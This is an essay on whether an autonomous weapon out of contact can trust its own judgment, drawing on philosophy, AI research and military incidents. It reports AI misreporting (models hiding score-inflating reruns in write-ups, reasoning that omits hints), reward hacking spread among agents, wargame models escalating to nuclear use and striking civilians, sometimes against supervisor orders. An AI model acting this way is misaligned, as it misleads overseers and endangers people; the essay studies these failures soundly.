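An agent can also lose its justification for trusting its own reasoning. In *Lucky to Be Rational*, Elga describes a pilot who concludes from some tricky calculations that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair people's thinking without their noticing. Pilots with hypoxia have crashed after "happily and confidently making horrible judgment calls". Elga concludes that she should become much less confident in her calculations.

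The altimeter reading is higher-order evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidence. It affects how far she should trust her conclusion about the fuel, though it isn't evidence about the fuel itself. In the version Ye describes in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, pilots in this state reach the correct conclusion only 50% of the time. A calibrationist thinks her confidence should match her expected reliability and so fall to about 50%.

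Some philosophers disagree. They say that if her sums were correct, the fuel gauge and the distance still show that she will reach Hawaii, because her altitude changes neither. This may be true of the evidence about fuel, but it is poor advice for a pilot, because one who had got the sums wrong would feel just as sure, follow the same advice, and crash into the sea.

Redoing her calculations won't help a pilot much while she is short of oxygen. She could put on a mask first, or radio someone on the ground. She knows to do this only because she has an altimeter, which works whether or not she is thinking clearly. A machine with faulty software may have no equivalent instrument that the fault leaves unaffected.

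The pilot's case also helps show what it means to judge the escort ship by its evidence. The 60% figure is the machine's conclusion. The machine's evidence is the radar track, the camera images and any information it has about its own accuracy. If this evidence supports only a 25% chance of attack, the machine's 60% estimate doesn't justify firing.

### The judge inside

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant described conscience as an inner court in which a person's thoughts accuse or excuse one another. He saw that if the accused were also the judge, the prosecutor would always lose. A person must therefore think of the judge as someone else, either a real person or an ideal one that reason creates. Kahn notes in *Kant's Theory of Conscience* that Kant often described this court as a divine tribunal. God would suit the role of judge because he could see the accused's real motives,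 although Kant didn't think that having a conscience proved that God exists.

For Kant, conscience can judge whether a person has honestly and carefully examined what he is about to do, but not whether he has the facts right. In an essay of 1791, he argued that he could be mistaken in believing an act to be right, though he couldn't be mistaken about whether he believed it. A Kantian conscience aboard the escort ship could at most establish that the machine had been diligent, and a diligent machine could still kill the fishermen by mistake.

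In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, Adam Smith wrote of examining his own conduct, "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons." One is the person who acted, and the other is an impartial spectator, who judges as a well-informed observer with no stake would. Smith thought the judge could not be the same as the accused in every respect, any more than a cause could be the same as its effect.

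According to Smith, we learn to take the spectator's view by noticing how other people react to us. In the chapter reproduced as *The Impartial Spectator*, he calls this the only looking glass in which we can see our conduct through other people's eyes. He also knew that this way of judging ourselves easily fails, and Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith and our Propensity to Deceive* quotes his remark that we often purposely look away from whatever might make us think badly of ourselves. His remedy was general rules, which we form by observing what people praise and condemn in many other cases. These rules are harder to bend when our own interests are at stake.

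An engineer could imitate Smith's division by having one copy of a model propose a shot and telling another to judge it impartially. But the second copy would have learned from the same data, so it might well make the same mistake. Smith's spectator is useful because it brings in what other people have taught us, and telling a copy to be impartial doesn't add that.

### What models know about themselves

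Tests of AI models give some idea of how reliable their self-checks are. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied when language models acted on their own predictions and when they handed the decision to a human. Each prediction had two possible answers, and the researchers set fixed penalties for errors and for human review. The models misjudged their own accuracy, and a smaller and a larger model in the same family could err in opposite directions. If one version of the escort ship's software is overconfident, the navy can't assume that the next version will be too.

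But the models' decisions came close to optimal when the researchers let them think for longer and spelled out the costs, and more training improved their accuracy further. This is good evidence that people can repair a model's judgement about when to act. The researchers knew the repair had worked because they had the correct answers, which a machine out of contact doesn't have.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested whether models could correct themselves without being told that they were wrong. When GPT-4 reviewed its answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after a second. Models did better when the researchers used the correct answers to tell them when to stop revising. GPT-4's results show that a review can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but current models are much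 stronger at mathematics, so the figures are a poor guide to how often they make mistakes.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted identical errors in a model's own earlier text and in a message from the user. On average, 14 open models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own text, though they could correct the same errors in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. So asking a model to look again can catch an error that it is able to recognise but has passed over. It won't help if the model has never learned to recognise what it is looking at, such as a fishing boat with a jammed throttle.

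Models may also be biased when they judge their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models score summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than others that human readers thought equally good. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those written by people and other models with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models favoured it more.

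Reading the model's account of its reasoning may not solve this problem, because the account can omit what influenced the decision. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched to the answer a hint suggested, its written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, the figure was 39%. If the escort ship fired because of the colour of a boat, its log might contain a sensible discussion of the boat's speed and omit the colour.

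Models may have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) artificially activated concepts inside models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, even though the text it was reading contained no clue. This falls far short of Kant's assurance that he could not be mistaken about what he believed.

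### Write-ups that overstated the results

Newer models have also given misleading accounts of their own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and asked them to invent a new way to train AI models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's didn't improve performance at all.

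Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually make a useless method look better, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that scored higher. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye don't claim to know how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

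The same thing could happen on the escort ship without anyone intending it. Suppose each check has an independent 30% chance of wrongly classifying a harmless boat as an attacker. If the machine checks up to five times and fires as soon as one check says "attacker", its chance of firing on a harmless boat rises to 83%. A log that recorded only the last check would make the shot look well founded. Reviewers would need the record of every check, not just the machine's summary. In Epoch's experiment, the most revealing evidence came from the transcripts the models produced while they worked.

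### Language models in command

Nobody has published a test in which a language model commanded real weapons while out of contact with humans, so the nearest evidence comes from simulated crises. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports that companies are already building, testing or selling agents based on language models to combine battlefield data and help manage battles, which gives the simulations some practical relevance.

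Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its own abilities, then predicted its opponent's next move, and finally chose what to announce and what to do. The announcement and the action didn't have to match.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none chose any of them. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war.

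GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found something similar in 320 games played by four models. In the basic version, 65% of games ended in war, but every game did when the models knew it would last exactly ten rounds. Letting the models communicate reduced the rate to 42.5%. Game theorists would expect a known ending to undermine cooperation, so this may not be a defect peculiar to machines. Still, exercises without time pressure may be a poor guide to how the escort ship's machine will act when it has forty seconds to decide.

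The models in Payne's games mostly justified escalation by the need to protect their credibility. Claude, playing a state under nuclear pressure, argued that backing down would show rivals everywhere that pressure worked, and it launched an expanded nuclear campaign. GPT-5.2 described one of its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident then escalated that strike to all-out war. These arguments are easy to follow because they resemble ones that human strategists have made, but that doesn't make them good reasons for using nuclear weapons.

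The games are especially relevant because every model had to examine itself before it acted. In one, Claude wrote that "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it threatened a strategic nuclear strike. In another, GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness had not yet led to "strong corrective mechanisms", and carried on as before. Both seem to have identified the problem correctly, but a self-check doesn't protect the people in the boat if it finds the error and leaves the decision unchanged. However, Payne didn't compare these games with games that had no self-examination, so the self-examination may have restrained the models in ways that the results don't show.

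The setting probably encouraged aggression. Every game produced a winner, and in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again. But earlier studies with other designs also found escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises one from 2024 in which all five models tested escalated, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones. In another, from 2025, some of twelve newer models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk.

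Drinkall's simulations came closer to the choice of individual targets. In each one, six copies of the same model ran six countries for 14 turns. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation, against 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The menu explicitly listed targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, so the models didn't hit them by misreading an image. Drinkall collected the models' reasoning but left studying how they justified these strikes for later.

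### Agreeing with oneself

One might ask a model the same question several times and act only if the answers agree. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* shows what this could achieve. Its researchers put each question to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on the model. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and every model chose actual use in less than 2% of its answers.

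A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Asking such a model again is clearly worthwhile. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear answers. A rule that required five matching answers would have blocked all of those nuclear answers.

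The same rule would have done less to restrain Gemini. It was the most consistent of the eight in these scenarios, with five matching answers to 72% of the questions, but it chose to use nuclear weapons most often. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show that Gemini was wrong, but it does show that a consistent model isn't necessarily restrained. Disagreement between runs gives the escort ship a good reason to hold fire, but agreement is a much weaker reason to shoot.

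### When 60% means 25%

Suppose the escort ship's machine consistently gives this boat a 60% chance of attacking, but only 25% of the boats it rates at 60% are attackers. Perhaps it was trained on naval exercises, in which fast boats were usually hostile, and is now used near a fishing port. If it fires, there is a 75% chance that it kills 4 fishermen, or 3 expected deaths. If it holds fire, there is a 25% chance that 10 sailors die, or 2.5 expected deaths.

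| Expected deaths per boat | If 60% are attackers | If 25% are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The machine fires | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| The machine holds fire | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| The machine blocks the boat's path | 0.6 | 0.25 |

The machine will use the first column and fire, although holding fire is the better choice according to the second. Over 100 such boats, it would kill 300 fishermen to save 250 sailors.

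The machine can't discover this by running its assessment again. The same software with the same data will give about 60% every time. A thousand repetitions would produce a very precise estimate of the software's output, but no new information about the boat. Rechecking the arithmetic wouldn't help either, because the arithmetic would be correct.

Blocking the boat's path is best in both columns. It is attractive if the machine's 60% estimate is reliable and more attractive if it isn't, because blocking doesn't depend on getting the probability right. If the machine can only fire or hold fire, it needs to estimate how likely it is to be miscalibrated.

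Suppose the machine's estimate of a 60% chance of attack means that the true chance is either 60% or 25%, and the machine cannot tell which. If it treats the two as equally likely, the chance of an attack is 42.5%. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths when that chance is above 29%, so a count of deaths still favours firing. The count would favour holding fire only if the probability of miscalibration were about 90% or higher. The balance-of-evidence rule allows firing only when an attack is more likely than not, so under that rule the probability that the machine is well calibrated would have to be at least 71%. Doubt about calibration therefore matters much more under a rule that protects possible civilians than under a simple count of deaths.

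### Fresh data

A check can count as evidence if it would probably have come out differently had the machine been wrong. New information from a sensor often meets this condition. Suppose the escort ship sends a small drone to look at the boat. In tests, the drone's camera detected a weapon on 80% of attacking boats and mistook fishing gear for a weapon on 10% of harmless ones. The chance of an attack then changes as follows.

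| | Starting from 60% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| The camera shows a weapon | 92% | 73% |
| The camera shows no weapon | 25% | 7% |

The machine may still be wrong about the starting figure, but the error no longer matters much. With either figure, firing leads to fewer expected deaths than holding fire if the camera shows a weapon, and more if it doesn't. A warning can work in a similar way. If 90% of fishermen and 10% of attackers would turn away when ordered to, a boat that keeps coming is 75% likely to be an attacker, even if the starting figure was 25%.

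The check has to use new data, though, because a second reading of the same radar return doesn't independently confirm the first. The machine also needs an error rate for the camera, which has to come from a source other than the camera. And if the software that misjudged the boat also interprets the drone's pictures, its earlier judgment may bias it toward identifying a weapon, much as the crew of the *Vincennes*, expecting an attack, reported that a climbing airliner was descending.

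### A different method

A second method can help even without new data, as long as it tends to fail in different circumstances. One program might classify the boat from its appearance, after training on thousands of images. Another might use only the boat's course and speed to calculate whether it will reach the supply ship. Bad training images would mislead the first program but would not affect the second program's calculation.

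If each method wrongly flags 20% of harmless boats, and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only 4% of them. If the second wrongly flags every boat the first does, the figure stays at 20%, and the second adds nothing. Real methods usually fall between these cases. Both methods might wrongly flag a fisherman whose throttle has jammed while he is heading straight for the supply ship, because his boat looks and moves like an attacker's.

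To establish how separate two methods are, engineers have to run both on boats whose identity they know and count how often the methods fail together. Names and code alone aren't enough, because two programs from different companies may have learned from the same recordings of exercises.

### A known track record

The most direct remedy for miscalibration is a record of how the machine's earlier estimates turned out. If the record shows that only 25% of the boats rated 60% likely to be attackers were attackers, the machine can treat its 60% as 25%. This avoids the circularity that troubled Alston, provided that someone or something other than the machine's classifier established what the boats were.

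A fairly short record can expose a large error. Suppose the navy identifies ten boats that the machine rated at 60%, and three or fewer turn out to be attackable. A well-calibrated machine would produce a result that poor only about 5% of the time, while a machine whose 60% ratings were right only 25% of the time would do so about 78% of the time. The result would be a good reason to stop the machine from firing until the navy had examined more boats, though it wouldn't prove that the ratings were wrong.

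Such a record can also show where not to use a machine. *REBAR* tested an autonomous drone's software in 215 simulated scenarios. Even in easy conditions, the drone scored poorly at holding off from marking targets near civilian bystanders. The researchers concluded that nobody should use it where bystanders were likely, which the drone could not have worked out by checking its own plans.

A track record applies only to similar conditions. One from a closed strait is weak evidence of how the machine will perform in a fishing ground, and a software update may make the old figures useless, since *Act or Escalate?* found that even models from the same family can err in opposite directions. Holding fire also produces more evidence than firing. A boat that sails past gives some evidence of how reliable the machine's 60% estimate is, while one that it sinks with everyone aboard may give none.

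## What a second judge adds

Suppose the escort ship's link comes back while the fast boat is still ten minutes away, and the machine asks an officer ashore whether to fire. The officer may know something about the boat that the machine doesn't. He may also be entitled to decide what the ship does.

People usually expect the same officer to have both authority and knowledge, but a person can have one without the other. A duty officer who sees only a message reading "60%" has authority over the ship but no more information about the boat than the machine has. A trawler skipper who radios to say that the boat is his cousin's has no authority over a warship, but the machine should hold fire if it has good reason to treat his report as true.

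The navy could measure the value of the officer's information by counting how many people die with his answers and without them, but that count wouldn't show whether he was entitled to give them, which is what the argument from standing is about. An admiral can give the ship authority before it sails, but nobody can look at the boat until it appears. So if the ship has adequate orders, losing the link mainly means losing information, and the size of that loss depends on how well the officer would have judged.

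### An officer with his own evidence

Suppose the officer has pictures of the boat from a patrol aircraft, which the machine can't see. He says "attack" for 90% of attacking boats and for 20% of harmless ones. If the machine is well calibrated, 60 of every 100 boats it rates 60% likely to attack are attackers. He will say "attack" for 54 of those and for 8 of the 40 harmless boats, so that answer raises the chance of an attack from 60% to 54/62, or about 87%. He will say "harmless" for 6 attackers and 32 harmless boats, so that answer lowers the chance to 6/38, or about 16%, which is well below the 29% threshold for firing.

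The machine should therefore fire only after a yes. It will still kill the fishermen in 8 boats and let 6 attackers through. Expected deaths are 0.92 per boat, compared with 1.6 if it fires without asking.

| Deaths per 100 boats | Fishermen | Sailors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine always fires | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| It fires after a yes and holds fire after a no | 32 | 60 | 92 |
| It blocks every boat's path | 0 | 60 | 60 |
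| It fires after a yes and blocks after a no | 32 | 6 | 38 |

The policy in the second row saves 128 fishermen but loses 60 sailors, so the sailors might not welcome the officer's help. Anyone who thinks that killing is worse than failing to save will value the policy more than someone who only counts deaths. If the ship can block the boat's path, it does better by blocking every boat than by asking the officer and then choosing whether to fire. His answer is still useful, because the ship can use it to decide which boats to block.

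All of this depends on him sometimes saying no. If he sees only the machine's own output and always agrees with it, the outcome for the people in the boat is the same as it would be without him, though his agreement may matter to a court martial. The chance of an attack stays at 60% and the expected deaths stay at 1.6.

A poor judge with a veto can be worse than no judge. Suppose an officer says "attack" for 70% of attackers and 40% of harmless boats. He is better than chance, but his "no" lowers the chance of an attack only to 43%. If we simply count expected deaths, the machine should fire anyway, and making it obey him raises expected deaths from 1.6 to 2.44. Under the balance-of-evidence rule, however, 43% is too low to justify firing, so his "no" should stop the shot. Whether he should have a veto depends on how much protection we think possible civilians are owed.

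### The cost of waiting

The officer also takes time to answer, and each attacker that reaches the supply ship while he is still looking at the pictures kills 10 sailors. Asking the good officer saves 68 lives per 100 boats, and 54 of those boats are attackers he would have confirmed. If the delay lets 7 of the 54 through, or about 13%, 70 more sailors die and asking him no longer saves lives overall. If killing one fisherman is as bad as letting two sailors die, asking him is still better until the delay lets through about 36%.

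If an officer needs one minute to decide, hardly any attackers should get through when their boat is ten minutes away, but most of them might when it is forty seconds away. Against a missile, waiting for the officer would defeat the purpose of having a gun.

As a compromise, the machine can ask at once and decide for itself if no answer has come by the last moment when it could still stop the boat. This keeps most of the benefit of a second judge with little delay. But it is safe only if the ship's orders already covered the boat, since losing contact should never expand what the machine is allowed to do.

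### People who change their minds

In the example so far, the officer forms his own view and sticks to it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people do this. Participants in a simulated drone war saw eight images in turn, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes.

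When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people, online). Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the first experiment and 65.0% in the second, but accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3% when the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement gave them no information.

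The participants weren't soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real targeting. Still, the result gives some idea of how much harm deference might do. If the good officer gave way to the machine in 58% of the cases where he would otherwise have said no, expected deaths would rise from 0.92 to about 1.31, and he would lose more than half of his value. A simple remedy would be to have him answer before he sees the machine's estimate, and then act on that first answer.

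Training may help as well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people of similar education from nine countries. Each had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. They then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

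The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' response is encouraging, since an adviser's record should affect how far one trusts it. But the cadets took the survey online for a little course credit, and the two groups took it three years apart.

Psychologists call this excessive reliance on machines automation bias. The much lower rates in the aircraft study may be partly due to the task. Bad advice is easier to resist when people can check it against something, and in the easier rounds of that study they could compare the aircraft with a guide. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second.

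Having the means to check isn't always enough, though. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a 1999 flight-simulator study in which participants knew that a computer aid could be wrong but the other instruments could not. Participants with the aid noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to announce, while those without it noticed 97%. In a small NASA study from 1992, an automatic checklist recommended shutting down one engine when the instruments showed that the other was more badly damaged. Three-quarters of the crews with the automatic checklist shut down the engine it recommended, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the automatic checklist had discussed less information first.

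For the escort ship, the first of these errors may be worse, because an officer who checks only the boats the machine flags will miss any it has wrongly classified as harmless.

People can also distrust a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the *Vincennes* as an example. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner and that the crew rejected its answer. French and Lindsay use the same incident to illustrate the opposite error, and write that Aegis took the airliner for a fighter and nobody in the command crew disagreed. The two accounts can't both be right, so the case is weak evidence for either bias.

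### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* states that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. In early April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed the pilot. Patriot units fired on 11 targets in that phase of the war. The other nine were ballistic missiles, and the Patriots hit them.

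Patriot is highly automated. Its manufacturer describes it as having a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, but the override did not save either aircraft.

One explanation is that the crews trusted the machine too much. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that the general in charge of the Army's air defence branch worried about "unwarranted trust in automation" and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. He only suspected this when the inquiry began, and there were other causes. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery was following its rules for self-defence and that the Tornado's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the British report also criticised Patriot's criteria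 for classifying targets, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had acted within its procedures. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist's study of the system, also attributes the shootings to both human and machine failures.

Even a vigilant crew would have had little evidence to contradict the machine, because most of what the operators knew about the Tornado came from the system that had misclassified it. A signal from the aircraft would have been independent evidence, but the equipment had failed, and the lack of a signal seemed to support the mistake. Ramos's platoon had a similar problem when all its information agreed but was wrong.

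The battery was also operating "autonomously", which in air defence usually means that a unit is cut off from its headquarters, not that a weapon has no crew. FlightGlobal links this to the state of the battery's communications equipment. An officer elsewhere with a list of returning flights might have recognised the Tornado, and his objection would have been much more useful than a second opinion from someone looking at the same screen.

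### Twenty seconds

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In a passage reproduced in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source says that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two sides' accounts at least partly compatible. They could be, since an army can require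 careful examination and still have officers who skip it. The dispute is about what happened in particular cases, and outsiders haven't been able to inspect the records.

If the sources are right, the officers added some information, but very little of the kind that was needed. Checking that the target is male can reveal that the system has marked a woman by mistake, but not that it has misidentified a man or marked one who has never fought for anyone. This kind of approval may satisfy a rule that a human must authorise each strike while doing almost nothing for the people the rule is meant to protect.

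Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue in its online journal *War Room* that we should expect such behaviour. They compare the human supervisor to Lucy in the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who wraps chocolates on a conveyor belt and, as it speeds up, resorts to stuffing them into her hat. In a fast war, sensors and drones would require more decisions than people could make. A backlog would form, and each decision would be more out of date than the last. To clear it, supervisors might approve targets in batches, accept whatever the machine recommended, or change its settings without permission. The army would still say that a human was in control, but the system would be slower than a machine alone and would behave in ways that nobody had tested.

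The backlog forms easily. Suppose one officer confirms targets for thirty ships and needs two minutes for each boat, so he can handle 30 boats an hour. If 40 arrive in an hour, 10 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them will wait another twenty minutes for an answer. By then most of the attackers will have arrived, and the loss from the delay will be far more than the 13% that confirmation can justify. He could keep up by cutting his time on each boat to ninety seconds, then sixty, until he was confirming targets the way Abraham's source described.

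Hill and Gerras support a sweeping conclusion with an argument and a few examples, but no experiment. In a sequel they quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." This may well be true of defending a fleet against a hundred missiles, but it is much less plausible for one boat approaching one ship. An army with too few supervisors can also sometimes train more of them or send out fewer machines. Their better point is that a navy has to test the whole arrangement at the speed at which it will be used, because it can't work out the value of confirmation from one calm officer and one boat.

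### When the confirmer is wrong

An officer can be wrong to say no even when he takes his time and defers to nobody. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson gives an example from the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo astonished expert commentators with a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The European champion Fan Hui said that people never play it because "it's just bad". AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it. Later analysis suggested that the move had won the game.

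If AlphaGo had needed Fan Hui's confirmation, he would presumably have refused. Simpson thinks commanders will face the same problem with machines that recommend plans. The plans that most surprise experts may be the most valuable, or they may be wrong, and the commander often can't tell which until it is too late. A commander who follows only the advice he already agrees with gains little from the machine.

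Something similar has happened in physics. Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, and its final answer was right on 49. Several of those 49 were at first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a wider audit, in which experts re-examined apparent mistakes on existing tests. They counted a mistake against the model only if the problem was sound, the official solution was correct and the grader had read the answer properly. After this re-grading, the leading models came close to solving the main tests.

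A navy should treat disagreements between the officer and the machine in the same way. If it counts every officer's no as the machine's error, it will underrate a machine that is better than its officers and may tighten the wrong rules. Physicists can redo a calculation, and usually everyone comes to accept the result, but the navy may never learn who was right about a boat that the machine has sunk.

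Confirmation is still useful. Asking the good officer in the example saves lives, even though he wrongly clears one attacker in ten and wrongly condemns one harmless boat in five. But a human's disagreement can't settle whether the machine's decision was justified. It is a reason to get more evidence when there is time.

### A second machine

When the escort ship is out of contact, its program cannot consult an officer, but the ship could carry a second program. The admiral might order the ship to fire only if both programs return "attack". The second program's veto would then come from the admiral, so if his orders were good enough without it, they would be good enough with it. The second program's value would be the information it could give the first about the boat.

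A second program will be of little use if it tends to be wrong about the same boats as the first. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million cases. Most versions almost never failed, but when one failed, others failed on the same case far more often than they would have by chance. Some cases were harder than others, and the students, though working separately, tended to go wrong in the same places.

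Language models have more in common than those students did, because their makers train them on much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. Buying the second program from a rival firm is still a sensible precaution, but a navy shouldn't expect too much from it.

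Shared errors can make a good program nearly worthless as a second judge. Suppose the second program wrongly classifies only 20% of all harmless boats as attackers, which seems as good as the officer. But among the harmless boats that the first program has already flagged as suspicious, it wrongly classifies 90%. It also correctly classifies 95% of the real attackers. If it classifies a flagged boat as an attacker, the chance of an attack rises only from 60% to 61%. If it classifies the boat as harmless, the chance falls to 43%, which isn't low enough to stop the shot if the decision rests on a count of deaths. So the navy has to test the second program on boats that the first has rated at 60%, because its accuracy on boats in general could be very misleading.

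A second machine is more likely to help when it is checking whether the first has followed a rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Another AI reviewed the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A reviewer like this could probably catch an escort ship that was about to fire outside its permitted area. But Vaid's reviewer needed only the rule and the code, whereas the escort ship's records may contain nothing that shows what the boat's crew intend.

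Vaid's other results are less reassuring about machines that learn from each other's approvals. Agents in a team could see a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record showed only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. When it showed a cheat that the tests had accepted, 94% of those who saw it cheated too. Even with the strict reviewer, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected. The agents seem to have learned from the record both that cheating was tolerated and how to do it.

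These were programming tasks, and the models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings worked well in some conditions. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after a second. A single warning was much less effective when the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted, and 82% still cheated.

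If thirty escort ships shared a log, one doubtful shot marked "confirmed" might influence decisions on the other twenty-nine. A second program that read the log might then approve shots because they resembled earlier approved ones, and its agreement with the first program would become weaker evidence about the boat. The navy could reduce this risk by hiding earlier verdicts from the second program and making it record its own answer before it sees the first program's. The navy would still need someone ashore to find out from time to time what the boats really were.
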